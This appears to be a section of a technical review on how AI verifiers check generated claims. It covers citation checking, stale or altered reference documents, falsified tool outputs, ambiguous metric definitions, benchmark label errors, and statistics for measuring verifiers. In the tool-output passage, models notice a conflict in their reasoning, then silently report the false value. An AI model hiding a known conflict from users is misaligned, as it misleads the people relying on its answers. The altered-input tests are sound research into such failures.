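In the first row, the index lacks 180 real works, so a verifier that calls every missing citation fabricated is wrong about most of the citations it flags. A more complete index reduces this error, but a missing entry is weaker evidence of fabrication when the generator invents fewer citations. The verifier should label a missing citation "not verifiable" unless the index is known to be complete for that kind of work.

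Naboulsi's checker returned "unverifiable" for a court decision if it found no match in CourtListener, a database of US cases. Academic databases don't cover court decisions, so the checker had no other source that could settle whether a case existed. Counting every unmatched case as invented would have mislabelled many real but little-known decisions.

One academic database, Semantic Scholar, was unavailable during the runs. Losing a source like this can make a real work look fabricated or unverifiable, but can't make an invented one look real.

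Naboulsi then had a language model with web search recheck the 31,980 citations that the databases had not confirmed. Web search widened the reference standard but left it incomplete. When the search tool worked badly, the model missed more real works and called them fabricated, so Naboulsi treats the fabrication rates from those periods as upper limits.

A database match could also be wrong. The procedure at first accepted every citation that the databases had confirmed, which had worked on earlier data but failed on the new citations. After Naboulsi rechecked 6,852 doubtful matches, the share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 30.2% to 33.6%. One person provided all the human labels, so the figures depend partly on that person's judgement.

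### Outdated, altered and corrupted sources

Three other studies from 2026 tested models that write answers. Their results are weaker evidence about verifiers, because verifiers are instructed to look for errors. The results are still relevant because the same models often do both jobs, and a verifier that searches for evidence also has to decide whether to rely on what it finds.

#### Old documents

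*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy in which the correct answer had changed. For example, doctors used to give beta-blockers routinely after certain heart attacks, but later guidance withdrew or narrowed that advice. The researchers asked each question first without a document, then with an outdated one. GPT-5.5 changed 74 of 83 correct medical answers to wrong ones.

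In one comparison, adding an outdated document to the prompt overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. Those figures rose to 66% and 75% when the prompt also instructed the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their own knowledge. Verifier prompts often contain a similar instruction to treat the reference as correct.

The models adjusted their answers only slightly when dates alone showed that a document was outdated. In 50 cases, the old document stayed the same and only the date the question was about changed, so that the document was valid at one date and outdated at the other. The two largest models did far better when the prompt stated when the old guidance had stopped applying. Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and Llama-3.1-70B in 47 or 50, depending on the format.

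A publication date shows when somebody wrote a document, but not when its advice expired. A register entry for the factory marked "412 workers, valid until 31 December 2024" should be easier to apply correctly than one marked "recorded in 2024".

Ahmed and colleagues also tried ranking search results partly by date. This reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points when the dates were accurate, but wrong dates could move outdated documents up the list.

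#### Altered legal sources

In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one EU law affects another, for instance by repealing it or extending its validity. Models answered them without documents, with the true legal texts, and with texts the researchers had altered, for example by changing the date a rule took effect. The prompt allowed models to discount a text that seemed misleading. The researchers ran a similar test on medical questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two of the seven models.

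| Subject and model | No documents | True documents | Altered documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU law, GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6 | 92.5 | 13.4 |
| EU law, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5 | 97.5 | 14.0 |
| Medicine, GPT-OSS 120B | 84.1 | 86.4 | 54.8 |
| Medicine, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.9 | 89.7 | 18.8 |

A model can't always detect a changed date if it has no other copy of the law. But both models answered most of the legal questions correctly without any documents, so the false texts led them to wrong answers on many questions they could otherwise answer correctly.

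Molfetta and colleagues argue that law is especially vulnerable because a legal claim is true only if a valid authority supports it. GPT-OSS fits this explanation, but Gemini did almost as badly in medicine. The researchers also report that larger models defer more to false sources. Llama-3.1 8B scored higher than GPT-OSS 120B on the altered legal texts (31.8%), but it also made less use of the true ones (68.0%). The pattern is weak within model families. GPT-OSS 20B scored 13.7%, about the same as the 120B version, and Qwen-3 8B did slightly better than Qwen-3 4B.

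#### Wrong tool outputs

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) altered the output that 14 models received from three tools. They replaced the correct answer in web search results, changed a main claim in another agent's summary of a document, and multiplied or divided the result of a calculation. The table shows how often the models used a plausible false value or claim in their final answers.

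| Tool | All cases | Cases the model got right without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Another agent's summary | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code execution | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Newer models did somewhat better, but GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each still adopted the false search result about half the time.

In the search and code tests, the models warned the user in only 4.2% of the answers that used a false value. Yet two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in their reasoning in 88% and 96% of the code runs where they reported the wrong number, and they had written down the correct number in 73% and 64% of those runs. A verifier that behaves this way can find evidence against a claim and still return "supported" without mentioning it.

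Prompts and labels helped a little in tests by Yang and colleagues. Telling six models to check conflicting results with further tool calls lowered adoption from 75.4% to 70.0% for search and from 40.2% to 30.4% for code. A "low reliability" label on the search results lowered adoption to 70.3%. Labels had a much larger effect on three of the four verifiers in the RFC test, probably because those verifiers also had the texts that contradicted the record. In the search test, the researchers had put the same false answer into the results for each question, so a model that distrusted them had little to rely on except its memory.

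### Why verifiers override some references and follow others

The swapped-reference and RFC experiments conflict less than they first appear to. Their main tests share no models, and the newest models in both usually followed what they were given. GPT-5 followed nearly all the wrong reference answers, and GPT-5.5 accepted the record in 15 of the 24 gap cases. Lee and colleagues count this as a success because they asked whether an answer matched the reference, while Shah and colleagues count it as a failure because they asked whether a document was still in force.

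The data support two explanations for the older models that disregarded wrong references, and both may be right. One is that a model overrides a reference when it is confident of a different answer. It may be sure of a basic scientific fact, but it is unlikely to remember whether RFC 6312 is still in force. The other is that a model rejects a reference that doesn't fit the question. "Bing Russell" is an absurd answer to a question about Mowgli, while "in force" is an ordinary status for a document.

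Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern in web search. Models adopted a plausible false answer 68.0% of the time, but adopted an answer from an unrelated question, such as "11" for the name of Germany's chancellor, only 12.6% of the time. These experiments can't fully separate the two explanations, because an absurd answer also conflicts more strongly with the model's existing knowledge.

It is less clear why the verifiers in the RFC test trusted the record over the texts. Shah and colleagues offer three possibilities:

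- The verifiers relied on the record because nothing suggested that it was incomplete.
- A short, explicit line just before the instructions had more influence than a conclusion they had to draw from two abstracts.
- They took the line as part of the question, and not as evidence to weigh.

The warning's effect favours the first explanation for Gemini and GPT-5.5, and less clearly for Claude. It counts somewhat against the second, because the line was equally short and prominent with and without the warning. But the researchers did not vary the line's length or position, and they tried only one wording of the warning. Warnings also don't always work. Shah and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which models that saw an earlier score moved their own scores towards it, even when told to disregard it.

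How information reaches a model can also affect whether the model repeats it. Yang and colleagues tested six models and found that they included 40.2% of false calculation results in their final answers when a tool returned them, but only 1.8% when the user put the same results in the prompt. The two set-ups also differed in other ways, including whether the model had a tool to call, so the source of the results may not explain the whole difference.

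A pass without comment doesn't show whether the verifier missed a conflict or detected it and followed the record. To find out, Shah and colleagues added an option to report that the record and the evidence disagreed. Gemini used it in 14 of the 24 gap cases, which suggests that it had often detected the conflict but had no suitable way to report it. Gemma used it three times, GPT-5.5 twice and Claude never.

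Across 576 correct answers, the four verifiers gave the verdict "reference conflicts with other evidence" only twice. A builder can therefore add this option with little risk of false alarms, though only one of the four used it much in this test.

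## When the dispute is about a definition

A company reports that "active customers rose 12%" over the past year. The verifier can read the company's whole customer database, and every record in it is correct and current. It still can't settle the claim, because nothing in the database specifies what makes a customer active. Two definitions are plausible:

| An active customer is one who | A year ago | Now | Change |
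|---|---|---|---|
| bought something in the last 90 days | 1,000 | 1,120 | +12% |
| logged in during the last 30 days | 1,500 | 1,425 | −5% |

Every record here is clear, but the rule for turning the records into a count is missing, so the verdict depends on which rule the verifier uses. An ambiguous register entry causes a similar problem.

| Definitions the verifier has | Verdict a careful verifier returns |
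|---|---|
| Purchases in 90 days | Supported |
| Logins in 30 days | Contradicted |
| Both, with no rule for choosing | Supported by the purchase count, contradicted by the login count |
| Neither | Not verifiable, because "active" has no definition |

The verifiers in the top two rows have the same data and make no mistakes, yet they return opposite verdicts. Adding another verifier would not resolve the disagreement, because it would also need a definition. A critic with only the login definition would tell the generator to replace the 12% rise with a 5% fall.

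A verifier with both definitions can at least calculate the change under each and report whether the choice affects the verdict. If purchases and logins had both risen 12%, the claim would hold under either definition. A verifier with neither definition should abstain and name the undefined term. The danger is that it picks a definition without saying so.

### Choices that models don't mention

In *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, Xu, Lin and Ma (2026) measured how often this happens when models turn plain-language questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. They wrote 204 sets of three requests. One request in each set left open how to do a calculation, and the other two each specified one way to do it.

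One set required the average rental price of films per day. Suppose one film costs $6 for two days and another costs $6 for six days. Averaging the two daily prices gives ($3 + $1) / 2 = $2.00, while dividing the average price by the average duration gives $6 / 4 = $1.50.

The four models, two from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, answered 80–98% of the specific requests correctly. The prompt asked them to state any important assumption and to add queries for other reasonable readings. But when a request could be read either way, they returned both readings in only 15–58% of the sets where they had answered both specific requests correctly. They mentioned that there was a choice in 38–70% of all sets.

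A verifier that recalculates a number can therefore make the same unstated choice as the generator and pass the claim, or make a different choice and raise a false alarm. Repeating the calculation doesn't help much. When Xu and colleagues sampled five queries per request on 55 of the sets, no model produced both readings in more than 14 of them. A single response from Claude Sonnet 5.5, with the prompt that asked about assumptions, covered both in 34.

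It worked better to split the task, with one model call deciding whether the request was ambiguous and separate calls then answering each reading. The share of ambiguous requests for which every reading was returned was 29 to 63 percentage points higher than with a single answer, and answers to clear requests were no less precise. Before calculating anything, a verifier could likewise check whether any term in the claim can reasonably be calculated in more than one way.

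Models seem able to spot an imprecise definition when asked to look for one. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), four models looked for ambiguities that the researchers had planted in business problems, and found the imprecise definitions with an F1 above 0.93. This test was easier than ordinary checking because the models were given a list of ambiguity types and told that each problem contained exactly three ambiguities.

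### Writing definitions for machines

A company can remove the choice by recording its definitions. A glossary does this in words, for example "active customer: a customer who has bought something in the last 90 days". That still leaves open whether a cancelled order counts. A semantic layer goes further and ties each business term to one calculation on named tables and columns. An entry might contain:

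- a name, "active customers"
- a description for people and models to read
- the calculation, which counts distinct customer numbers in the purchases table over the 90 days before the reporting date
- the filters, which exclude cancelled orders and staff accounts
- the date from which the definition applies

*A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases* (2026) describes a system built on entries of this kind. The model reads the description to work out which term the user means, and a program uses the stored expression to build the query.

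Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026), in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, distinguish two ways to provide definitions. The first is to put them in a document in the prompt, but the model can ignore or misapply them. The second is to write them as code that generates the query, so a request for an undefined measure produces an error.

With such an entry, a verifier can check whether the report used the right definition and applied it correctly, and whether the definition was in force on that date. For the first check, the verifier confirms that the 12% comes from the purchase count and not from another measure of activity.

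Applying a definition incorrectly often means counting the wrong thing. If 1,120 customers made 2,600 purchases, a query meant to count customers returns 2,600 if it counts rows in the purchases table. *GROUND* (Pillai, 2026) describes a program that checks, before a query runs, that it uses the approved formula, links the tables in an approved way, counts the right unit, includes the required filters and stays within the data the user may see. If a check fails, the model receives a list of the faults and can revise the query up to three times or abstain.

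The date matters because companies change their definitions. Suppose the company switched from counting purchases to counting logins during the year. Last year's report gave 1,000 active customers and this year's gives 1,425, and each number is right under the definition used at the time. A generator that compares the two reports will find a rise of 42.5%, although the purchase count rose by 12% and the login count fell. The verifier has to check that both numbers use the same definition. *Data Engineering Patterns for Cross-System Reconciliation in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) describes tools that store definitions as version-controlled code, which keeps a dated history of every change. It also describes a real conflict, in which the billing and network departments of broadband companies report different numbers of subscribers.

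### Data agents with and without definitions

Several experiments in 2026 gave models the same questions with and without a semantic layer. Rumiantsau and Fokeev, who work for the semantic layer vendor Cube, used a document of about 9,000 characters and 99 questions about a retail database. Ganz and Perigaud (2026), who work for another vendor, dbt Labs, tested the form of semantic layer that generates the query. In *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, they used 11 questions about an insurance company and asked each one 20 times. Pillai used 40 questions about US vehicle safety.

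| Experiment | Model | Correct without definitions | Correct with definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rumiantsau and Fokeev | Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.5% | 67.7% |
| Rumiantsau and Fokeev | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5% | 68.7% |
| Rumiantsau and Fokeev | GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 68.7% |
| Ganz and Perigaud | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.0% | 98.2% |
| Ganz and Perigaud | GPT-5.3 Codex | 84.1% | 100% |
| Pillai | Claude Opus 4.8 | 65% | 68%, or 100% with the full system |

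In the retail test, the document helped most where the database's structure was misleading. One table recorded the stock of each product every day. Without the document, models often added up the daily figures and reported about a thousand times the true stock. Even with the document, nearly a third of the answers were wrong, often because the question needed a calculation that the document didn't define.

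The near-perfect scores in the insurance test apply only to questions that the semantic layer covers. With the original tables, the layer covered 8 of the 11 questions, and both models got those 8 right and the other 3 wrong. Ganz and Perigaud then had a model write three more tables to cover the remaining questions, which produced the scores above. They point out that an uncovered question produces an error message, while a model that writes its own query may return a plausible wrong number. A verifier that receives this error message has a reason to abstain.

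In the vehicle-safety test, definitions alone raised accuracy by only three points. They stopped the model from omitting required filters, which it had done on 73% of questions, but a third of its answers still drew on data the user had no right to see. The full system added the checks but also gave the model the access rules and the approved links between tables, so the checks account for only part of the final gain.

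The checks also don't reliably catch a term that nobody has defined. When a user asked for a "year-over-year change" that was not among the approved measures, Opus 4.8 invented a formula in all three runs. Even growth needs a written formula, because "rose 12%" can mean a change between two dates or between two yearly averages, which can differ.

### Did crime in downtown Seattle fall by 36%?

The experiments so far tested agents that answer questions. *Thucy* (Theologitis and Suciu, 2026) describes a system that checks claims against several databases it has never seen before. A lead agent, the Verifier, directs three others. One summarises what the databases contain, one answers questions about their tables and columns, and one writes and runs queries. The Verifier returns "verified", "partly verified", "partly inaccurate" or "inaccurate", along with the queries behind its verdict so a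 person can rerun them.

Thucy was right 94.3% of the time on TabFact, a collection of claims about Wikipedia tables, compared with 88.7% for the best earlier system. Thucy's lead agent ran on GPT-5 and the earlier system on GPT-4-turbo, so a better model may explain some of the gain. Each TabFact claim concerns a single table, so the result doesn't measure how well Thucy works across databases.

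A definition can change the result of a check. One news story reported that violent crime in downtown Seattle had fallen by 36% between the summers of 2024 and 2025. Thucy had the police department's crime records but no definition of "downtown", so it chose three neighbourhoods and also tried adding a fourth. It found a modest rise or a slight fall, depending on the definition, and returned "inaccurate".

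Theologitis and Suciu then edited the queries to count crimes within a given distance of the central library. Violent crime rose from 30 incidents to 37 within 0.5 km, but fell by 22% within 0.7 km and by 4% within 1.5 km. They later found the original source, a business association, which said the figure covered the police department's "M sectors". Given that wording, Thucy counted 105 incidents in 2024 and 67 in 2025, a fall of 36.2%, and returned "verified".

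The crime records were the same for both verdicts. Thucy listed its chosen neighbourhoods under "assumptions", which was good practice, but its verdict was too strong. "Contradicted if downtown means these neighbourhoods" would have been accurate. About half of the records also had no neighbourhood, a fault in the data that Thucy did not detect.

Searching for a definition that makes the numbers match is risky, because with enough neighbourhoods and distances to try, one will probably fit by chance. The "M sectors" result is convincing because the definition came from the source of the claim. A verifier should trace a claim to its source and take the definition from there before it calculates. The date of a crime can also need a definition. Thucy counted these crimes by the date they were reported, but for another claim about Seattle it counted crimes by the date they happened.

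Commercial data agents now also include critics. Delphina describes one in its documentation that runs after the company's agent answers a question. The critic reviews the question, the SQL, the query results and the answer, then shows a green, amber or red verdict. It treats any number it can't trace to a query result as a likely problem. Delphina warns in the documentation that the critic "can be wrong" and tells users to treat its verdict as a reason to look closer.

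Tracing numbers would not settle the claim about active customers, because 1,120 and 1,425 both come from real query results. The critic's "knowledge gap" label is more relevant. The critic applies it when a finding stems from missing documentation, and another agent collects these gaps each day and ranks them by how often they occur. A company could use that list to decide which terms to define next. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes an agent that failed to use information it had from a business that never supplied it. A better model can fix only the first kind of failure.

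### When the benchmark's answer is only one reading

Researchers compare text-to-SQL systems on collections of questions, each paired with a reference query. A system's query counts as correct if it returns the same result as the reference. Audits in 2026 found that many of these references are wrong and that many questions have more than one reasonable answer.

*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports faults in 263 of 498 examples (52.8%) from BIRD, a widely used text-to-SQL benchmark, and in 76 of 121 (62.8%) from a newer one, Spider 2.0-Snow. Some faults concerned definitions. One BIRD question asked about pupils in grades 1 to 12, but the reference query used enrolment for "K-12", which includes kindergarten. Other reference queries calculated a patient's age by subtracting the year of birth from the current year,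 which gives the wrong age before the patient's birthday. In 78 of the faulty BIRD examples, the question was ambiguous.

The researchers then took 100 BIRD questions, corrected the 48 that had faults, and rescored 16 systems. One system, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to joint first, while the previous leader fell to seventh. The systems moved five places on average. A sample of 100 questions is small for ranking 16 systems. The corrections also included rewording 19 questions, so some systems may have improved because the questions were clearer.

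BIRD's maintainers released a corrected version in November 2025, but many errors remain. In *SALUS*, Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026) checked 200 BIRD examples by hand and found 68 errors, 47 of which were still in the corrected version. They also built an automatic audit in which four models write their own queries and the system looks for informative disagreements with the reference. From its results, they estimate that about 37% of the corrected version is faulty. They calculate that this many faults would make it impossible to reliably distinguish the top system from the next 20. The calculation assumes that corrections would affect each system independently, so the true number may be fewer than 20.

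The automatic audit caught 127 of 134 wrong queries in a test set, but only 4 of 7 errors in the underlying data and 6 of 8 misunderstandings of the subject. Zhou and colleagues explain that the four models all read the same faulty data or all lack the same background knowledge, so nothing makes their answers differ from the reference.

Published error rates for BIRD range from about 7% to over 50%, partly because auditors define "error" differently. One BIRD question asks how many accounts in North Bohemia made a transaction with a particular bank. The reference query counts transactions and returns 2,260, while counting each account once gives 55. Xu and colleagues treat the question as allowing either count. Jin, Zhu and colleagues class similar reference queries that fail to count each item once as errors, and most readers would probably call this one an error too.

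Other questions have two readings that are closer to equally reasonable. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) gives the example of "Fresno schools", where Fresno is both a city and a county. The reference query used the county, so a system that used the city lost the point.

Xu and colleagues found that about one in ten of BIRD's 1,534 development questions gives a different answer under another reading. They selected 79 questions for which two authors judged both readings valid. On these, four models scored 25% against BIRD's references and 57% when either reading counted as correct. The references also reflect their writers' habits. When several rows tie for the highest value, BIRD's references usually return one of them, while those in two older collections usually return them all. On such questions, a score mainly measures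 whether a system shares the writers' habits, and a high score doesn't show that the system would warn a user about the choice.

### Whose judgement is the standard?

The same question arises when gold labels come from people's opinions. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used 1,600 summaries of news articles that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. A language model rated the same summaries, and Narayanan calculated the correlation between its scores and each group's, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

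| Quality rated | Model and experts | Model and crowdworkers | Experts and crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Consistency is the closest of the four to grounding, since it concerns whether the summary's facts match the article. A builder would conclude that the model was a fairly good judge if they tested it against the experts, but a useless one if they used the crowdworkers.

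The crowdworkers agreed with one another, so carelessness is unlikely to explain why the model predicted their ratings poorly. One crowdworker's ratings correlated at 0.61 to 0.63 with the average of the other four. A weak model doesn't explain it either, because the experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better. Across six versions of the model, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowdworkers stayed at 0.05 or below.

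The experts' ratings varied with which program had written the summary, while the crowdworkers' varied with which article it summarised and hardly at all with the program. The experts' ratings are therefore more useful for choosing between programs, but Narayanan doesn't claim that either panel is right. The crowdworkers also rated the summaries only once, while the experts rated them twice and saw one another's scores before the second round, which may have brought their ratings closer together. The study covers one collection of summaries and one family of models.

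"The verifier agrees with human judgement" is therefore incomplete until someone specifies which humans, just as "active customers rose 12%" is incomplete without a definition of "active". A verifier that closely matches lawyers' judgements may pass a summary that misleads their clients, and labels from only one group would not show that the two disagree.

The company can settle the definition of "active customers" by writing down one calculation. Written instructions may not be enough for a word such as "coherent", since both of Narayanan's panels had the same ones. The builder then has to decide whose judgement the verifier should reproduce, and collect the gold labels from those people.

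## Measuring a verifier and maintaining its reference standard

Once a builder has decided whose judgement the verifier should reproduce, they can test it by comparing its verdicts with those people's gold labels. Two measures from medical testing describe the result:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of bad claims that the verifier flags. If it flags 90% of them, its false acceptance rate is 10%.
- **Specificity** is the share of good claims that the verifier passes. If it passes 90% of them, its false alarm rate is 10%.

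A "bad" claim here is one that the verifier should flag. Some papers do the opposite and define sensitivity as the share of correct answers that a judge accepts, so sensitivity figures are comparable only between papers that define it the same way.

### Why overall accuracy misleads

Overall accuracy is the share of all claims that the verifier judges correctly. When bad claims are rare, it depends almost entirely on how the verifier judges the good ones. The table shows three verifiers that each check 1,000 claims, 50 of them bad.

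| Verifier | Bad claims caught | Good claims flagged | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 0 | 0 | 95.0% |
| 60% sensitivity, 98% specificity | 30 | 19 | 96.1% |
| 90% sensitivity, 90% specificity | 45 | 95 | 90.0% |

The verifier that passes every claim is useless, yet it is more accurate than the one that catches 45 of the 50 bad claims. Choosing between the other two verifiers depends on whether catching 15 more bad claims is worth 76 more false alarms.

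In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight models judge one another's answers to multiple-choice questions. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy, but about 81% of those answers were right, so a judge that accepted all of them would have done nearly as well.

Abstentions and unreadable replies also affect the score. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that gave only two readable answers to 1,000 cybersecurity questions, both right. The benchmark's scoring program ignored unreadable answers and gave the model 100%. Counting them as wrong gives 0.2%. A builder should therefore report both how many claims a verifier settled and how often it was right about them.

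### Testing on the generator's own errors

The test claims should be a random sample of what the generator writes, and the people who label them should not see the verifier's verdicts. The sample has to include claims that the verifier passed, since any false acceptances are among them. The audit of GANDR, a system for legal work, included too few passed claims, so its estimate of the verifier's catch rate was probably too high.

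Planted errors and errors by other models are easier to collect, but they underrepresent the errors that the verifier shares with its generator. A builder who replaces the generator therefore has to measure the verifier again.

Testing a verifier on real errors takes a lot of labeling. If 5% of claims are bad, people have to label about 1,000 claims to find 50 bad ones. If the verifier flags 40 of those 50, its measured sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval still runs from about 67% to 89%.

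### Five verifiers, one set of citations

Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, measured how much a reported error rate depends on the verifier. Four open models answered scientific questions, both alone and with the prompts of two published research systems. Five verifiers then judged whether the cited passages supported the answers. The share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%, depending on the verifier.

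The researchers had also tested the verifiers on 208 pairs of a claim and a passage that people had labelled.

| Verifier | Supported claims accepted (specificity) | Unsupported claims flagged (sensitivity) |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B, a small model trained to check citations | 90% | 54% |
| The checker from OpenScholar, a research system | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS, an open-source checking tool | 30% | 96% |
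| DeBERTa-NLI, a small classifier | 25% | 97% |

No verifier did well on both measures. Their results differed partly because some verifiers require more support than others before accepting a citation. When Goo and colleagues adjusted three verifiers to catch the same share of unsupported claims, all three sent people a similar number of claims to review.

These three verifiers also judged the same 300 citations from the models' answers. The published percentages imply the following counts.

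| Verifier | Citations flagged | Also flagged by AttrScore-3B | Also flagged by GPT-4o | Also flagged by DeBERTa-NLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 13 | – | 5 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 5 | – | 11 |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 53 | 9 | 11 | – |

The verifiers agreed on most citations because they passed most of them, but they often disagreed on which to flag. Differences in strictness explain some of this disagreement, since DeBERTa-NLI flagged 9 of the 13 citations that AttrScore-3B flagged, along with 44 others. They can't explain why AttrScore-3B and GPT-4o, which flagged similar numbers of citations, had only 5 in common.

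Goo and colleagues conclude that unsupported rates from different papers are comparable only if the papers used the same verifier and procedure. Their verifiers were small or, like GPT-4o, no longer current. But the newer models in Leung and colleagues' citation test also differed widely in how many good citations they rejected.

### A threshold with a guaranteed catch rate

The remedy that Goo and colleagues propose is to choose the verifier's strictness from labelled examples, using a method called split conformal prediction. The verifier has to return a score for each citation, with a higher score meaning that support is more likely. The builder collects n citations that people have labelled unsupported, runs the verifier on them and sorts their scores. For a target catch rate of 1 − α, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where

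k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

The verifier then flags every citation that scores at or below the threshold.

Suppose the builder has nine unsupported citations and wants to catch 90% of new ones. Then k is 9, so the threshold is the highest of the nine scores. A new unsupported citation is equally likely to fall into any of ten positions: below all nine scores, in one of the eight gaps between them, or above them all. The verifier misses it only if it scores above all nine, so the chance of flagging it is at least 90%. With fewer than nine examples, no threshold based on their scores can guarantee 90%.

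This reasoning depends only on the order of the scores, so it holds even for a poor verifier. But a poor verifier needs a high threshold, which flags many good citations.

The guarantee holds on average over the sets of examples a builder might have collected, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that catches less than the target. The "+ 1" in the formula matters mainly for small sets. With 25 examples and a 90% target, the formula's threshold caught 92% on average, while a threshold set at the 90th percentile of the examples' scores caught 85%. With 200 examples, the two were almost the same.

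The guarantee also assumes that the labelled bad citations resemble the ones the generator will produce. Goo and colleagues tested this assumption by setting the threshold on claims paired with the wrong passage from the right paper, which the verifier could easily recognise. The threshold caught 90% of similar pairs, but only 37% of 71 harder pairs in which the passage was on topic and contradicted the claim. Raising the target to 98% increased the share of harder pairs caught to only 61%.

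Setting the threshold from the harder pairs restored the 90% catch rate on those pairs. But the verifier then flagged about 46% of the citations in the models' answers, compared with 3–6% for the two research systems at the original threshold. The harder pairs were close to a worst case, so the original threshold probably catches between 37% and 90% of a generator's real errors.

Goo and colleagues recommend labelling at least 200 flagged citations from the system in use. But if people label only flagged citations, they will miss the unsupported citations that scored well and set the threshold too low. A random sample avoids this problem, but if 5% of citations are unsupported, people must label about 4,000 to find 200 of them.

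The guarantee covers whether the reference supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. When the researchers compared the same verifier's verdicts with the "yes" or "no" conclusions of medical studies, agreement was near chance.

### Correcting a rate for known errors

Sometimes a builder only needs to know what share of claims is bad, for instance to compare two generators. The share that the verifier flags is a biased estimate because it includes false alarms and leaves out missed errors. If t is the true share of bad claims, the verifier flags

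sensitivity × t + (1 − specificity) × (1 − t).

Solving for t gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If a verifier with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 flags 60% of claims, the estimated share of bad claims is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1), or 50%. In a set of 100 claims, 50 of them bad, this verifier would be expected to flag 45 of the bad claims and 15 of the good ones, 60 in total.

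*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula, from a 1978 paper on medical screening, to language models that judge answers. The correction matters most when the generator makes few bad claims. With the error rates above, the verifier would flag 33% of claims if only 5% were bad.

Uncorrected rates also make comparisons between generators unreliable, as in this invented example.

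| Generator | Bad claims | Sensitivity | Specificity | Claims flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 90% | 70% | 42% |
| New model with half as many errors | 10% | 90% | 70% | 36% |
| New model with as many errors, but harder to catch | 20% | 60% | 70% | 36% |

A builder who sees the flagged share fall from 42% to 36% can't tell whether the new model makes fewer errors or more convincing ones. If the builder uses the verifier's error rates on the old model's claims, the formula estimates that 10% of the new model's claims are wrong in both cases. The true figure is 20% if the errors are only more convincing.

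The error rates from the labelled test don't apply to the citations in the models' answers. DeBERTa-NLI accepted only 25% of supported claims in the test, so it should have flagged most of the citations in the answers. It flagged at most about 18%, which the formula converts to an impossible true unsupported rate of about −260%. The verifier must have accepted a far larger share of good citations in the answers than in the test. Goo and colleagues may be right to attribute much of the strict verifiers' high unsupported rates to false alarms, but their evidence is the error rates from this test.

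Even suitable error rates are only estimates. If they come from 100 good and 100 bad labelled claims, the variance formula that Lee, Zeng and colleagues use gives the corrected rate of 50% a 95% confidence interval of about 41% to 59%, even if the verifier checks millions of other claims. With 500 of each, the interval is about 46% to 54%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggest starting with about ten labelled claims of each kind, then adding more of whichever kind contributes more to the uncertainty.

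It may be better to skip the verifier and have people label a random sample of claims. If they labelled 200 claims and found half of them bad, the confidence interval for the share of bad claims would be about 43% to 57%, which is narrower than the one from the corrected rate. Choi and colleagues compared the two approaches for 56 pairs of a model and a judge. Measuring the judge's error rates required fewer human labels than measuring the model's accuracy directly in only 6 pairs, even if the judge's calls were free. For questions with images, it never required fewer labels.

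The correction is more useful when a builder can reuse the same error rates for many batches from the same generator. It still gives only a total, so it doesn't identify which claims are bad.

### What faulty gold labels do

All these methods assume that the gold labels are right. Suppose 400 of 4,000 claims are bad, and the verifier has 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The labelers identify 90% of the bad claims and mark 5% of the good ones as bad. If their errors are independent of the verifier's, the results are as follows.

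| Claim | Label | Number of claims | Flagged by the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Bad | 360 | 342 |
| Good | Bad | 180 | 9 |
| Bad | Good | 40 | 38 |
| Good | Good | 3,420 | 171 |

The verifier flags 351 of the 540 claims labelled bad, so its sensitivity appears to be 65%, although it is really 95%. Even though 94.5% of all the labels are right, a third of the claims labelled bad are good, because good claims are much more common than bad ones and 5% of them are mislabelled. The apparent specificity, 94%, is close to the true one.

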